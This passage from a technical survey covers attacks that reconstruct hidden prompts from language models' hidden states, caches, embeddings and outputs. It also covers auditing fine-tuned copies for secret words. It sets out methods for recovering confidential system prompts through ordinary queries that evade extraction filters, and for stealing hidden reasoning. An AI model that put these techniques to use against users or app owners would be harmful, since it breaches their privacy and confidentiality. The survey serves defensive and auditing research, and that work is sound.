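An attacker who knows only the base weights similarly needs to know whether an inverter will work on a customer's fine-tuned model. Wan and colleagues provide a little evidence. After LoRA fine-tuning, the output lookup recovered text slightly better on ChatGLM but worse on Llama in almost every layer, with the largest losses in the last few.

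### Reading the difference between two models

Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not look for the secret word in the copies' own hidden states. They gave both models the same prompt and passed the verbalizer the difference between their hidden states at the same token:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{copy}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

The subtraction should remove most of what the two models share, including much of the information about the prompt, and leave what fine-tuning added. But the verbalizer had never trained on differences, so the researchers first checked whether it could handle vector arithmetic. They tested it with analogies, such as the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The expected answer appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never did.

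Blasi Núñez and colleagues then tested the copies on 20 harmless requests, such as writing a poem about rain in the desert. The verbalizer wrote four descriptions of each difference, and it succeeded if any of the four contained the secret word. For most copies, it succeeded at one or more tokens. The best tokens were in the system prompt and formatting before the user's request, where the hidden states are the same whatever the user asks. An auditor could therefore find the word without designing a prompt or letting the copy generate any text. At these tokens, a word tended to turn up either for all 20 requests or for none, so they recommend checking several of these tokens. Within the request, success rates were mostly below 30%.

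Some of the successes are weak evidence because the expected word also appeared often for unrelated copies. With Qwen, "book" appeared for 40% of the differences from copies unrelated to books, and "song" was also common for copies unrelated to songs. Gemma-3-12B gave the weakest results overall.

Further training helped one of the two models they tried. They trained the autoencoder on differences from six copies, with an extra reward when a description contained the right word, and tested it on seven copies with other words. This time the prompts were direct requests for the secret, and the verbalizer wrote one description per difference.

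| Autoencoder | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 35.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.9% | 10.0% |

Even after training, Qwen's verbalizer rarely found "flag" or "flame", and it began to mention "snow" for several copies with other words. For Gemma, words that had almost never appeared before training remained rare afterward. Torrielli and colleagues used different prompts and tokens, so their rates are not comparable with these, and it is unclear whether subtracting the base model works better than reading the copy directly.

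The method did worse when there was no single word to find. Three copies of Qwen had been fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and such training can make a model behave badly in other areas too. An AI agent studied the evidence from each method and described what it thought the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. Natural language autoencoders averaged 2.7, compared with 3.2 for an Activation Oracle and 3.6 for the Activation Difference Lens, which combines several simpler tools. An agent that could only chat with the original and fine-tuned models scored 1.8.

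The descriptions contained clues, but they usually began by describing a format, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial advice only in passing. Because nearly all the descriptions mentioned the format and only some mentioned the advice, the agent took the format to be the main finding.

### The text-inversion objection

A tool that reads a model's hidden states, such as an activation oracle, can seem to reveal what the model is thinking when it is only repeating text the model has been given. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) call this text inversion in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. For example, an oracle might explain that a model is about to abandon a calculation because it is unsure about modular arithmetic. If the preceding sentence mentions modular arithmetic, the oracle may simply have recovered those words. About 600,000 of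 the roughly one million examples in an oracle's training train it to identify nearby words.

In one experiment, Jakkli and colleagues gave a model maths problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement. They then gave the oracle only the hidden states for 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning about both kinds of problem. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

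Oracles can sometimes detect changes in a model's hidden states that don't show in its text. When Jakkli and colleagues pushed a model's hidden states slightly towards the concept of pirates, the oracle detected the change before the model's writing had visibly changed. A language model given only the writing detected nothing unusual.

The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders, because they begin by learning to summarise the preceding text, and a verbalizer could earn a high reward by quoting it. But quoting can't explain the results on identical prompts. If the descriptions depended only on the text, "moon" would appear equally often for the moon, ship and snow copies. Instead, each copy's own word appeared in 12% to 25% of its descriptions, and the other copies' words in at most 2.8%. The tokens in the identical prompts also come before the model's reply, so the verbalizer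 could not have guessed the word from the model's hints. For Qwen, such guesses may explain why the rate was higher over the whole conversation than in the identical part.

The same comparison rules out another explanation that Jakkli and colleagues raise, that a verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge. The three copies of each model share one verbalizer, so its own knowledge can't show which copy has which word.

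This shows that the hidden states contain the secret word, but not that the rest of a description is accurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to rebuild a hidden state while being wrong about what that state does in the model. In the moon example, the description mentioned a quiz with facts about the moon, but the prompt contained no such facts, and the model was hiding the word. An auditor who read only this description would learn the word but not that it was a secret.

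The control also needs several copies with different, known secrets. An auditor who has only one suspicious model can't make that comparison, and the false appearances of "book" show why the comparison matters. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest using descriptions from unrelated copies of the same base model as a baseline, which would require the auditor to obtain or train some.

An attacker's goal is text inversion, so a reader that only restates the prompt is enough. The secret-word tests provide little evidence of how well such a reader would work on a fine-tuned copy, because they checked the descriptions for one word that fine-tuning had taught the model and did not measure how much of the prompt the descriptions reproduced.

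## Reconstruction when the model's weights are available

Anyone with a model's weights can run any text through the model and see the resulting hidden states. If they also have the hidden states of every token in an unknown prompt, they can try candidate tokens until the states match. This method needs no trained inverter and can recover the prompt exactly, so it is the standard for judging transferred inverters.

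### Why different prompts give different states

Matching identifies a prompt only if no other prompt produces the same states. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts produce different states, even at the last token alone, if the model reads from left to right, has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, and consists of smooth (real-analytic) functions. Its starting weights must also come from a continuous random distribution, and its training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1.

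The proof considers two different prompts $s$ and $s'$. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be the last hidden state for prompt $s$ when the model has weights $\theta$, and define

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The two prompts collide when $g(\theta) = 0$. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as $x^2 - 1$ is zero at only two points on the number line. So if even one choice of weights separates the prompts, the weights that make them collide form a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that separate the prompts, for example by making the last position attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ.

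With random starting weights, the probability that two given prompts collide is then zero. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. Training doesn't change this, because a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but almost never collapses a region with positive volume into one with zero volume.

The proof ignores the rounding that real computers do. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) notes that it also doesn't cover common training practices such as gradient clipping. Nikolaou and colleagues still found no collisions when they compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs per model. Storing the weights in 4 bits per number caused none either. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states themselves, 8 bits caused no collisions but 4 bits caused a few, mostly in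 deeper layers. The most similar prompts also became harder to tell apart as the context grew longer.

### SipIt, one token at a time

SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, needs the model's weights and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. It relies on each token's state depending only on that token and the ones before it.

1. SipIt runs the model on candidates for the first token and compares each result with the first observed state. It keeps the token whose state matches within a small tolerance.
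2. It adds candidates for the second token after the recovered first one, and compares the results with the second observed state.
3. It repeats this for each later position until it has the whole prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "The patient has a fever" and SipIt has recovered "The patient". It tests continuations such as "The patient is" and "The patient has", and only "has" reproduces the third state. SipIt doesn't need the rest of the sentence for this step, because later words can't affect the third state.

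SipIt tests at most $T \times V$ candidates to reconstruct a prompt of $T$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, whereas testing whole prompts could take $V^T$ tests. With Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, a 10-token prompt needs at most about 1.3 million tests instead of about $10^{51}$.

SipIt also uses gradients to try promising candidates first. It starts with a provisional input vector for the next token and adjusts it to bring the predicted state closer to the observed one. It then tests the real token nearest to this vector. If that token fails, SipIt excludes it and continues. The table shows the results.

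| Model | Prompts | Tokens per prompt | Tokens recovered | Average time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 100 | 20 | 100% | 28 seconds |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 112 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights | 50 | 10 | 100% | 549 seconds |

Ten of the GPT-2 prompts were random strings of tokens, which would be hard for a trained inverter to reconstruct because it relies on likely wording. Testing candidates in random order also recovered every GPT-2 prompt but took about 139 times as long. SipIt tested an average of roughly 270 candidates per token for Llama. At 55 seconds per token, a 4,000-token prompt would take about two and a half days on one GPU.

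Deployed language models usually keep vectors for all earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new word. *Shadow in the Cache* describes an attack that tests candidates against the cache of a single layer, much as SipIt tests them against hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that data-protection rules should treat stored hidden states like prompts.

### Knowing when the recovery is right

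In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) studied a variant that finishes adjusting the provisional vector before choosing a token. It then tests the nearest tokens, from nearest to farthest, and accepts the first whose state matches. If none matches, it chooses the nearest token.

This method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web texts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidates per token. Doubling the adjustments raised this to about 84%, and also increasing the candidates to 10,000 raised it to 97.5%. Most of the errors at the first setting were therefore near misses. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the slower setting of the new method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds.

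The study's more useful result is a way to detect errors. After choosing each token, the method runs it through the model and measures the remaining mismatch. For correctly reconstructed prompts, the total mismatch stayed around $10^{-11}$. For the others, it jumped at the first wrong token and ended about ten orders of magnitude higher. Anyone with the weights can therefore check a reconstruction without knowing the original text. SipIt makes the same check whenever it accepts a token, but a trained inverter used alone does not.

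Słowikowski and Majewski also conclude that names and numbers are easier to recover than common words such as "the" and "of", whose starting vectors have many close neighbours. Common words dominated their list of errors, but this would happen even if every token failed equally often. Error rates for each token would be better evidence.

### Longer prompts and larger models

Two attacks from 2025 recover prompts in split inference when the attacker has the weights of the earlier layers. Both first estimate the input vectors for all positions together, then convert these estimates into tokens.

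Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, find input vectors $v_i$ by minimising

$$\lVert F(v) - A \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i \min_t \lVert v_i - E(t) \rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the computation of the earlier layers, $A$ is the table of observed states, and $E(t)$ is the model's starting vector for token $t$. The second term keeps each $v_i$ close to a real token, because many vectors that correspond to no text produce nearly the right states.

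The attack then works from left to right. At each position, it tests the 10 tokens nearest to $v_i$ and 10 that are likely under a smaller language model, and keeps the one whose state is closest to the observed state. Testing the whole vocabulary would in theory recover the prompt perfectly but take far longer.

In the hardest test with four participants, the attacker had to work back through 60 of Llama-65B's 80 layers. The attack recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 22.8% for the best earlier attack. It also recovered 66% of names and other key terms in full. Without the penalty and the candidate tests, accuracy was 38.5%. In one long review printed as an example, nearly all the errors were in the opening words. Flight JP650 became "pp250" and 28th August became "8th August", but the rest of the review was correct.

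*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) attacks much longer prompts. Its method for deep layers, Token Basis Selection, estimates each input vector as a weighted sum of basis vectors calculated from the model's table of starting vectors. This keeps the gradients from growing too large as they pass back through many layers. The attack then picks the token whose starting vector has the highest cosine similarity to each estimate.

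From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B, the attack recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.9 for matching tokens, so roughly one token in eight was wrong or missing. It recovered none of the long Llama-3 prompts exactly. In one case it returned "boyfriend" instead of "friend", although "friend" was the third most similar token. Testing a few of the nearest tokens against the observed state, as Qu and colleagues do, would probably have corrected this error. The attack exactly reproduced 50% to 64% of the long coding prompts given to Qwen2.5-Coder.

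Token Basis Selection reproduced fewer prompts exactly from deeper layers of Llama-2-7B. For prompts of up to 63 tokens, it reproduced 48% exactly from layer 8, 27% from layer 24 and 4% from the last layer. SipIt's perfect results on GPT-2's last layer suggest that such losses come from the search method rather than from missing information, though the two methods were tested on different models.

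Adding noise to the states as a defence also disrupts the remaining layers, which need accurate states. Qu and colleagues' attack still recovered 79.5% of tokens even when the noise was strong enough to make the generated text much worse. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 ways of adding Gaussian noise to single hidden states, and none gave even moderate privacy while keeping the states moderately useful.

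### When the attacker has slightly wrong weights

SipIt tolerates some mismatch between the predicted and observed states. If $e_t$ is the mismatch for the correct token at position $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the smallest distance between the states that any two candidate tokens produce there, recovery still works as long as

$$\lVert e_t \rVert < \frac{\Delta_t}{2}$$

If the closest two candidates are 0.6 apart, for example, a mismatch below 0.3 leaves the correct token closest to the observed state. Wrong weights also cause a mismatch, so the same condition limits how wrong they can be. The 4-bit experiments probably don't test this, because SipIt appears to have used the same rounded weights that produced the states.

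Qu and colleagues study what they call the grey-box setting, in which the customer has fine-tuned an open model with LoRA. Each participant knows the base weights and its own share of the LoRA weights, but not anyone else's. The attacker first sets the unknown LoRA weights to zero and recovers a prompt as if the earlier layers were unchanged. It then holds that prompt fixed and adjusts the LoRA weights to reduce the mismatch with the observed states. It repeats the two steps for five rounds.

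This recovered 85.4% of tokens for Guanaco-65B, and 90.5% and 89.9% for two 30-billion-parameter models. These scores alone don't show how much estimating the LoRA weights helped, since after light fine-tuning the base weights may be accurate enough on their own.

Dong and colleagues got much worse results when they used Llama-3's weights to attack two related models, a copy fine-tuned for medicine and Llama-3.1. Their attacker can obtain hidden states for its own texts but doesn't have the target's weights. On coding prompts, Token Basis Selection scored an F1 of 19 for the medical copy and 16 for Llama-3.1, compared with over 90 with the correct weights and the best settings. Training Llama-3 to imitate the target's states raised these scores only to 30 and 17. The attack may be more fragile than Qu and colleagues' attack because it never tests candidate tokens, and the models may also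 have changed more.

Dong and colleagues got better results with a trained inverter, a T5 model that they trained on Llama-3.1's hidden states for general prompts and then ran unchanged on Llama-3's. It scored an F1 of 79 on mental-health prompts, close to its result without transfer. This is a direct example of zero-shot transfer, although between closely related models. On coding prompts, the inverter's F1 was 41 but its BLEU score was only 2, so it recovered little beyond common tokens. It can also omit whole sentences from long prompts.

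An unrelated model's states have different coordinates, so running the correct token through it does not produce a matching state. The attacker must then obtain the weights of the model that produced the original states or use one of the bridges that transferred inverters depend on.

### Why one vector is not enough

An embedding made by averaging hidden states doesn't allow a search one token at a time, even with the right weights. For a two-token text, the embedding $e$ satisfies

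$$2e = h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_1, x_2)$$

To test a candidate for $x_1$ alone, the attacker would need $h_1$, but the embedding contains only the sum $h_1 + h_2$. They would have to test both tokens together, and for a text of $T$ tokens the number of possibilities is again $V^T$. Many encoders also let each token's state depend on later tokens, so even knowing $h_1$ would not let the attacker test the first token alone.

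The theorem doesn't cover averaged states either. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* reports no identical pairs in a sample of averaged embeddings from DNA models, but this doesn't prove that all such embeddings differ or that anyone can invert them.

The theorem applies to the last token's state, but that state has the same search problem. SipIt needs the states of all positions, although Bell describes it as recovering a prompt from the last token's state. Trained inverters such as Rep2Text remain useful for single vectors because they can predict likely text without testing every possibility.

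### What an auditor gains

An auditor with the weights and a full set of hidden states can recover the input with SipIt, without training an inverter or finding an alignment map. A trained inverter may be faster, especially on long prompts. The auditor can check its output by running the text through the model and comparing the states. The first position where the states differ is where the reconstruction goes wrong.

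Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that when a tool fails to find information about the input in a hidden state, the information must still be there. But their theorem also applies to an untrained model with random weights, so the presence of the input in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it.

Trained readers are more useful for questions that can't be answered from the input text, such as what fine-tuning added to a model. The secret-word experiments with unchanged verbalizers are an example. Access to hidden states for such work also creates a privacy risk. One possible attacker Dong and colleagues consider is an outside auditor who receives the states for safety checks and secretly keeps them to reconstruct users' prompts.

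## Inverters that read a model's outputs

A customer of a chat service sees only the model's text and sometimes its next-token probabilities. Both depend on the model's whole input, including parts the customer can't see. Companies that build apps on language models usually put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before each user's message, and many want to keep them secret. An inverter that reads outputs is designed to reconstruct a hidden system prompt, or the prompt behind a reply that another user has published.

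Outputs avoid the problem of rotated coordinates. A language model scores every possible next token by computing $Wh$, where $h$ is the last hidden state and $W$ has one row per token in the vocabulary. Rotating the hidden states by $Q$ does not change these scores, because $W$ then undoes the rotation:

$$(WQ^\top)(Qh) = Wh$$

The 500th score therefore belongs to the same token in every model with the same vocabulary, so an inverter might work on all of them without an alignment map. Text is shared even more widely, since models with different vocabularies still write the same words.

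### Probabilities for one token

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, trained an inverter to recover prompts from the next-token probabilities of Llama-2 7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The inverter splits the log-probabilities into 42 blocks, and small networks turn each block into an input vector for T5-base, a language model with 222 million parameters, which then predicts the prompt. They trained the inverter on about 2.3 million prompts and did the same for the chat version of Llama-2 7B.

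On new prompts of up to 64 tokens, the inverter reproduced 26.6% exactly for the raw model and 23.4% for the chat model. Its other reconstructions often had the right form but the wrong details. For example, it turned a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize.

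The inverter needs almost the entire list of token probabilities, because much of the information is in those of very unlikely tokens. Few services return the whole list, but some let customers add a bonus to any token's score. If the service always returns the highest-scoring token, a customer can find the smallest bonus that makes a given token appear. If "fever" appears only with a bonus above 7, its log-probability is 7 below that of the most likely token. Measuring every token this way can take hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

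To test transfer, Morris and colleagues ran the two inverters unchanged on larger Llama-2 models. The table shows token F1, which scores matching tokens regardless of their order. The prompts were general instructions like those used in training, requests for code, and requests from Anthropic HH, a dataset for training assistants to be helpful and harmless.

| Trained on | Run on | Instructions | Code | Anthropic HH |
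|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 7B | 77.7 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| 7B | 13B | 54.9 | 48.4 | 44.3 |
| 7B | 70B | 53.0 | 52.1 | 44.8 |
| 7B chat | 7B chat | 75.8 | 76.6 | 55.6 |
| 7B chat | 13B chat | 43.6 | 37.3 | 32.5 |
| 7B chat | 70B chat | 43.1 | 36.5 | 32.2 |

Morris and colleagues conclude that the inverters transfer "reasonably well" and do best on code. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, call the same transfer poor. The results for chat models, the kind most services offer, support the harsher judgement. The inverter kept only 48 to 58% of its score on them, and it lost the most on code. As a rough baseline, GPT-4 scored 30 on the code prompts when given only a few examples and the 7B chat model's most likely next tokens, while the transferred inverter scored about 37.

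The raw models' inverter kept 63 to 80% of its score, so it still recovered many of the right words. The study doesn't give exact-match rates for the larger models, but they were probably low. Even on its own model, the chat inverter reproduced only 6.6% of the Anthropic HH prompts exactly, with a token F1 of 54.

A shared vocabulary is therefore not enough for an inverter to transfer between models. Each number in the output corresponds to the same token across the models, but the exact probabilities of unlikely tokens differ, and the inverter relies on those small values.

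### Compressing the probabilities

PILS, short for "prompt inversion from logprob sequences", uses far fewer probabilities per token and reads them for several tokens of the reply. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, base it on the fact that a model calculates all its next-token probabilities from one much smaller hidden state. If $w_i$ is the row of $W$ for token $i$, the log-probability of that token is

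$$\log p_i = w_i \cdot h - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the same for all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the log-probability of a fixed reference token $r$ removes $Z$:

$$\log p_i - \log p_r = (w_i - w_r) \cdot h$$

Each such difference is a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$. If $h$ has $D$ numbers, then $D$ independent differences determine $h$, and therefore the whole list of probabilities. For example, suppose $h$ is a single number and the rows for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. If the first token's log-probability is 3 above the third's, then $2h = 3$ and $h = 1.5$, so the second token's log-probability is 1.5 above the third's.

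An attacker who doesn't know $W$ can't calculate $h$, but the differences contain the same information as $h$, in different coordinates. In practice PILS uses $D + 100$ randomly chosen tokens, in case some of the differences are nearly redundant. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about 4,600 log-probabilities per generated token instead of 100,277.

With one generated token, PILS did about as well as the earlier inverter. With 64 tokens, it recovered 51.1% of general instructions to Llama-2 7B Chat exactly, compared with 23.4% before. On code prompts it reached 60.5%, while the best earlier method reached 16.9%. Longer outputs help because models tend to repeat or paraphrase parts of the prompt as they answer.

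Compression brings the coordinate problem back, because the differences depend on the model's own $W$. To use the inverter on a new target, Nazir and colleagues take the tokens that both vocabularies contain. They then look for the hidden state $x$ that would make the source model produce similar log-probabilities for those tokens:

$$\min_x\ \lVert W_{\text{shared}}\, x - \ell_{\text{shared}} \rVert^2$$

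Here $\ell_{\text{shared}}$ holds the target's log-probabilities for the shared tokens, and $W_{\text{shared}}$ holds the source model's rows for them. PILS calculates the source model's probabilities from $x$ and gives them to the inverter in compressed form. Like ALGEN, PILS uses least squares, but it needs no leaked pairs because the shared tokens link the two models. The number of shared tokens must exceed the dimension of the source model's hidden state, which is 4,096 for Llama-2 7B. Llama-2 easily meets this condition with Mistral (24,184 shared tokens), GPT-4o (13,324) and Llama 3 (9,651).

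The results were still disappointing. The table gives token F1 for an inverter trained on 16 generated tokens from Llama-2 7B Chat.

| Target | Instructions | Code | Anthropic HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 84.2 | 82.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama-2 13B | 47.4 | 48.0 | 23.8 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 37.7 | 43.1 | 19.1 |

On Llama-2 13B, PILS was only slightly better than the 2023 inverter on instructions, and worse on Anthropic HH. Nazir and colleagues suggest that PILS learned to use details specific to the source model. That would explain why its larger gains on the source model mostly disappeared on the others.

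### Many replies and no probabilities

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who later developed ZSInvert, use only text in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024). Their inverter, output2prompt, reads 64 replies to the same hidden prompt, generated with enough randomness that they differ. T5 encodes each reply separately and then writes one prompt from all the encodings. Training used 30,000 prompts and took four hours on one GPU.

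They trained it on replies from Llama-2 7B Chat and ran it unchanged on models from three other developers.

| Target | Exact match | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B Chat | 21.1% | 56.8 | 79.5 | 0.97 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.0% | 33.4 | 61.5 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 7.0% | 32.4 | 61.0 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2B | 6.1% | 31.0 | 57.7 | 0.92 |

For Mistral, the token F1 of 61 is far above PILS's 38 on the same kind of prompt, even though PILS also used probabilities.

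Zhang and colleagues call the loss from transfer small because cosine similarity stays above 0.92, but this measure is high even for poor reconstructions. Attempts to make Llama-2 7B Chat reveal its prompt averaged a cosine similarity of 0.86 with a token F1 of only 37. The exact-match rate fell by more than half on every new model, so after transfer the inverter usually paraphrases the prompt.

The quality of the paraphrases varied. The prompt "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" was reconstructed from GPT-3.5's replies as a request for the god's name, but from Gemma's as a multiple-choice question that didn't mention Japan and offered Poseidon as an answer.

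A paraphrase of an app's system prompt can be enough to copy the app, so Zhang and colleagues also trained an inverter to recover system prompts, using replies from GPT-3.5. Its input is 64 short outputs from the target model in response to four ordinary requests, such as "Give me 16 short sentences that best describe yourself." Its token F1 was 74.7 on GPT-3.5, 74.5 on Mixtral 8x22B, 69.2 on Llama-3 70B, 61.1 on GPT-4 and 52.6 on Qwen1.5-110B.

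These scores overstate what an attacker could expect from a real app. GPT-3.5 wrote the training and test prompts from the same instructions, so they were similar in style and length. On 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, the inverter scored only 37.6, even when tested on the same model it was trained on.

In 2023, Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and turn off random sampling. This no longer looks safe for system prompts, because an attacker can get varied replies by asking different questions. The questions are ordinary, so a filter for prompt extraction attempts would not catch them.

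### The target model as decoder

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Inv²A, which uses the target model itself to write the prompt. Inv²A keeps the target's weights fixed and trains T5's encoder to turn a reply into vectors that the target takes in place of word vectors. The encoder first learns to place replies to the same prompt closer together and replies to different prompts further apart. It then learns to produce vectors from which the target writes the correct prompt.

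Inv²A needs one reply to recover a user's prompt and uses eight for a system prompt. It also needs access to a model's weights, but that model may not have to be the target. When Ye and colleagues used Qwen2 as the decoder for replies from Llama-2, BLEU fell only from 35.2 to 33.4.

They tested transfer from Llama-2 7B Chat on eight collections of instructions and reran output2prompt for comparison. Their results differed clearly between text and probabilities when the target was Llama-2 13B. The first two rows of this table come from the tests described above, which used different prompts, so the methods can be compared only by how their scores change from left to right.

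| Inverter | What it reads | Token F1, 7B Chat | Token F1, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Language Model Inversion* | Probabilities for one token | 75.8 | 43.6 |
| PILS | Probabilities for 16 tokens | 84.2 | 47.4 |
| output2prompt | Text | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| Inv²A | Text | 65.9 | 64.5 |

The inverters that read text performed almost as well after transfer. Two models from one family probably give similar answers to the same question even when they assign different probabilities to unlikely words.

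Transfer to other models was harder. On Llama-3 8B, Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen2-7B, Inv²A's token F1 was 54 to 55, and exact matches fell from 10.4% on the original model to between 0.9% and 3.8%. GPT-4o, given only four examples and no training for the task, scored 44 to 48. On Anthropic HH prompts, GPT-4o beat the transferred output2prompt on all four new targets and recovered about as many exact prompts as Inv²A. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so an attacker with a current model might do better without training an inverter.

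How Inv²A ran on the new models is unclear. Ye and colleagues write that they connected the trained encoder to each new model without further training. But the encoder was trained to produce vectors of 4,096 numbers for Llama-2 7B, and Llama-2 13B takes vectors of 5,120. Ye and colleagues may have kept Llama-2 7B as the decoder and used the new models only to generate replies. In that case, the attack would need a single reply from the new target and no access to its weights.

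### Predicting the prompt backwards from one reply

Suhail and colleagues also work from one reply, and their inverter doesn't need the target model's weights. They train a language model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. Given a reply in reverse order, the model generates the prompt from its last token to its first.

The inverter's training text comes from the target model, Qwen3-0.6B. Starting from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, the model generates text until it reaches 256 tokens, and the result is reversed. One pass through the vocabulary produces about 38 million tokens. The inverter is then fine-tuned on 400 real prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, together with Qwen's replies to them.

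The reported exact match for Qwen3-0.6B Chat is 64.8, but this can't be the percentage of prompts recovered word for word. A perfectly recovered prompt also scores 100 on token F1, so the average token F1 would be at least 64.8, but it is 63.6. The 64.8 may instead be the share of tokens in the right position. Output2prompt, retrained on Qwen's replies, had a lower BLEU (41 compared with 63) but a slightly higher ROUGE-L (70 compared with 67).

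When Suhail and colleagues gave a Qwen-based inverter replies from Llama-2 7B Chat, apparently without retraining it, ROUGE-L fell from 67 to 33 and BLEU from 63 to 17, but cosine similarity fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. They report that the inverter also recovered exact tokens much less well from GPT-4o. They still describe the transfer as successful because the meaning was similar, as measured by BERT F1, which compares words by their vectors in another language model. But BERT F1 was 82 for GPT-4o and 81 for Qwen itself, so it did not reflect the loss of exact wording. These tests support recovery of a prompt's general subject on a new model, but not "near-exact" reconstruction.

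Attackers can use the same approach to recover other hidden text. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes training an inverter on one model's answers and reasoning, then using it to reconstruct another model's hidden reasoning.

### What a reply can't reveal

Słowikowski and Majewski recovered short prompts almost perfectly from GPT-2's hidden states, which differ from prompt to prompt. Different prompts can, however, produce the same reply. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce "2". An inverter given only this reply cannot determine which sum the user typed, even with a better bridge between models.

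Part of a system prompt may also have no effect on the replies an attacker sees. Zhang and colleagues describe an assistant that acts as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a futurist. Unless the attacker types that word, output2prompt would recover only the instructions for the historian.

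## Inverters trained on many languages

Almost every inverter described so far was built for English. A stolen vector database may hold texts in any language, and the thief may not know which. A thief who can query the target encoder, or has its weights, can train an inverter on large amounts of text in several languages. The two main studies of this approach both use vec2text.

### Four European languages

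In *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024) attacked multilingual-e5-base, an open encoder that covers 94 languages. They collected 3 to 5 million sentences in each of English, French, German and Spanish, cut them to 32 tokens, and trained a separate inverter for each language. They also trained a mixed inverter on 1.25 million sentences from each language. The slowest training run took about eight days on four GPUs.

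The table shows the results on 500 test texts per language, after 50 rounds with a beam of eight. BLEU measures how much the recovered text overlaps with the original in runs of one to four words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Exact match, own inverter | Exact match, mixed inverter | BLEU, own inverter | BLEU, mixed inverter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.0% | 7.4% | 48.5 | 32.0 |
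| German | 47.4% | 29.6% | 69.5 | 54.1 |
| French | 54.4% | 49.6% | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| Spanish | 65.0% | 56.8% | 80.0 | 77.7 |

The mixed inverter lost little on French and Spanish but much more on German and English. A thief therefore doesn't need to know which of these languages a text is in. In one example, it exactly reconstructed all four language versions of a headline about Ford recalling 1.3 million SUVs over exhaust fumes. The English version took six rounds, while the Spanish one took 50 rounds with the widest beam.

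English did worst even though it had the most training text. The texts in the other languages were human-checked machine translations from English, and translated text may be more predictable. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues translated the English test texts into Spanish and back. Scores fell, so they rejected it. But the inverter had been trained on original English, so the translated English differed from its training data. A fair test would also require training an inverter on translated English.

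Length may also explain part of the gap. When Chen and colleagues raised the limit to 64 tokens, English texts averaged 38 tokens and Spanish texts averaged 63. The collections are translations of each other, so Spanish apparently needs many more tokens for the same content, and a 32-token Spanish text contains less to recover than an English one of the same length. With the higher limit, exact matches in Spanish fell from 65% to 33%.

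Chen and colleagues also tested each inverter on the languages it was not trained on. An inverter tends to write in its training language, so even a good reconstruction may share almost no words with the original. They therefore machine-translated the output into the original's language before scoring it. Translation raised the English inverter's BLEU on Spanish embeddings from 4.3 to 12.4. The highest score for any pair of languages was 13.7. Translation can also add errors. In one Spanish example, the company name Ford was translated as "vado", which means a river crossing.

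### Twenty languages

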